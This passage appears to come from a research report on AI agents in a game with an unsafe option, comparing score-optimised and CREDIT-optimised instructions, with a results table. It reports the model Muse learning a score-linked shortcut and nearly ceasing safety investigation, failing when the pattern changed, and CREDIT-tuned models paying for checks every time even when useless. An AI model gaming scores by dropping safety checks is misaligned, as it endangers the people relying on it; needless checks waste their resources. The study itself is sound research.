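Malenfant also varied what the players could learn about the environment without investigating. In the original game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value, but the instructions didn't mention this. An automatic method for improving instructions, which used only scores and records of past games, led Muse to learn the pattern. Muse then avoided the highest-valued option and almost stopped investigating. Malenfant tested the improved instructions in games with the pattern removed or reversed, and compared them with instructions from a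 second method, CREDIT, which rewarded investigating only when it improved the result.

| Muse's instructions | Highest value always unsafe | No pattern | Lowest value always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22% success, 51% investigated | 89%, 87% | 100%, 85% |
| Improved using scores | 100%, 0.3% | 12.5%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Improved using CREDIT | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

While the pattern held, a player who used it could earn up to 1.00, compared with 0.55 for one who relied on warnings, because it avoided the cost of investigating and could also do its own task. Better information about the environment thus reduced effort and raised payoffs. But the players kept using the pattern after it stopped holding, when a warning would have been worth far more than its price.

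The CREDIT instructions protected Muse against such changes, but they also made it investigate when it didn't need to. When the lowest-valued option was always the unsafe one, a player could succeed by choosing the highest-valued one. Investigating then improved the result in only 7% of cases for Muse and none for Opus, yet both models still paid to investigate every time under their CREDIT instructions.
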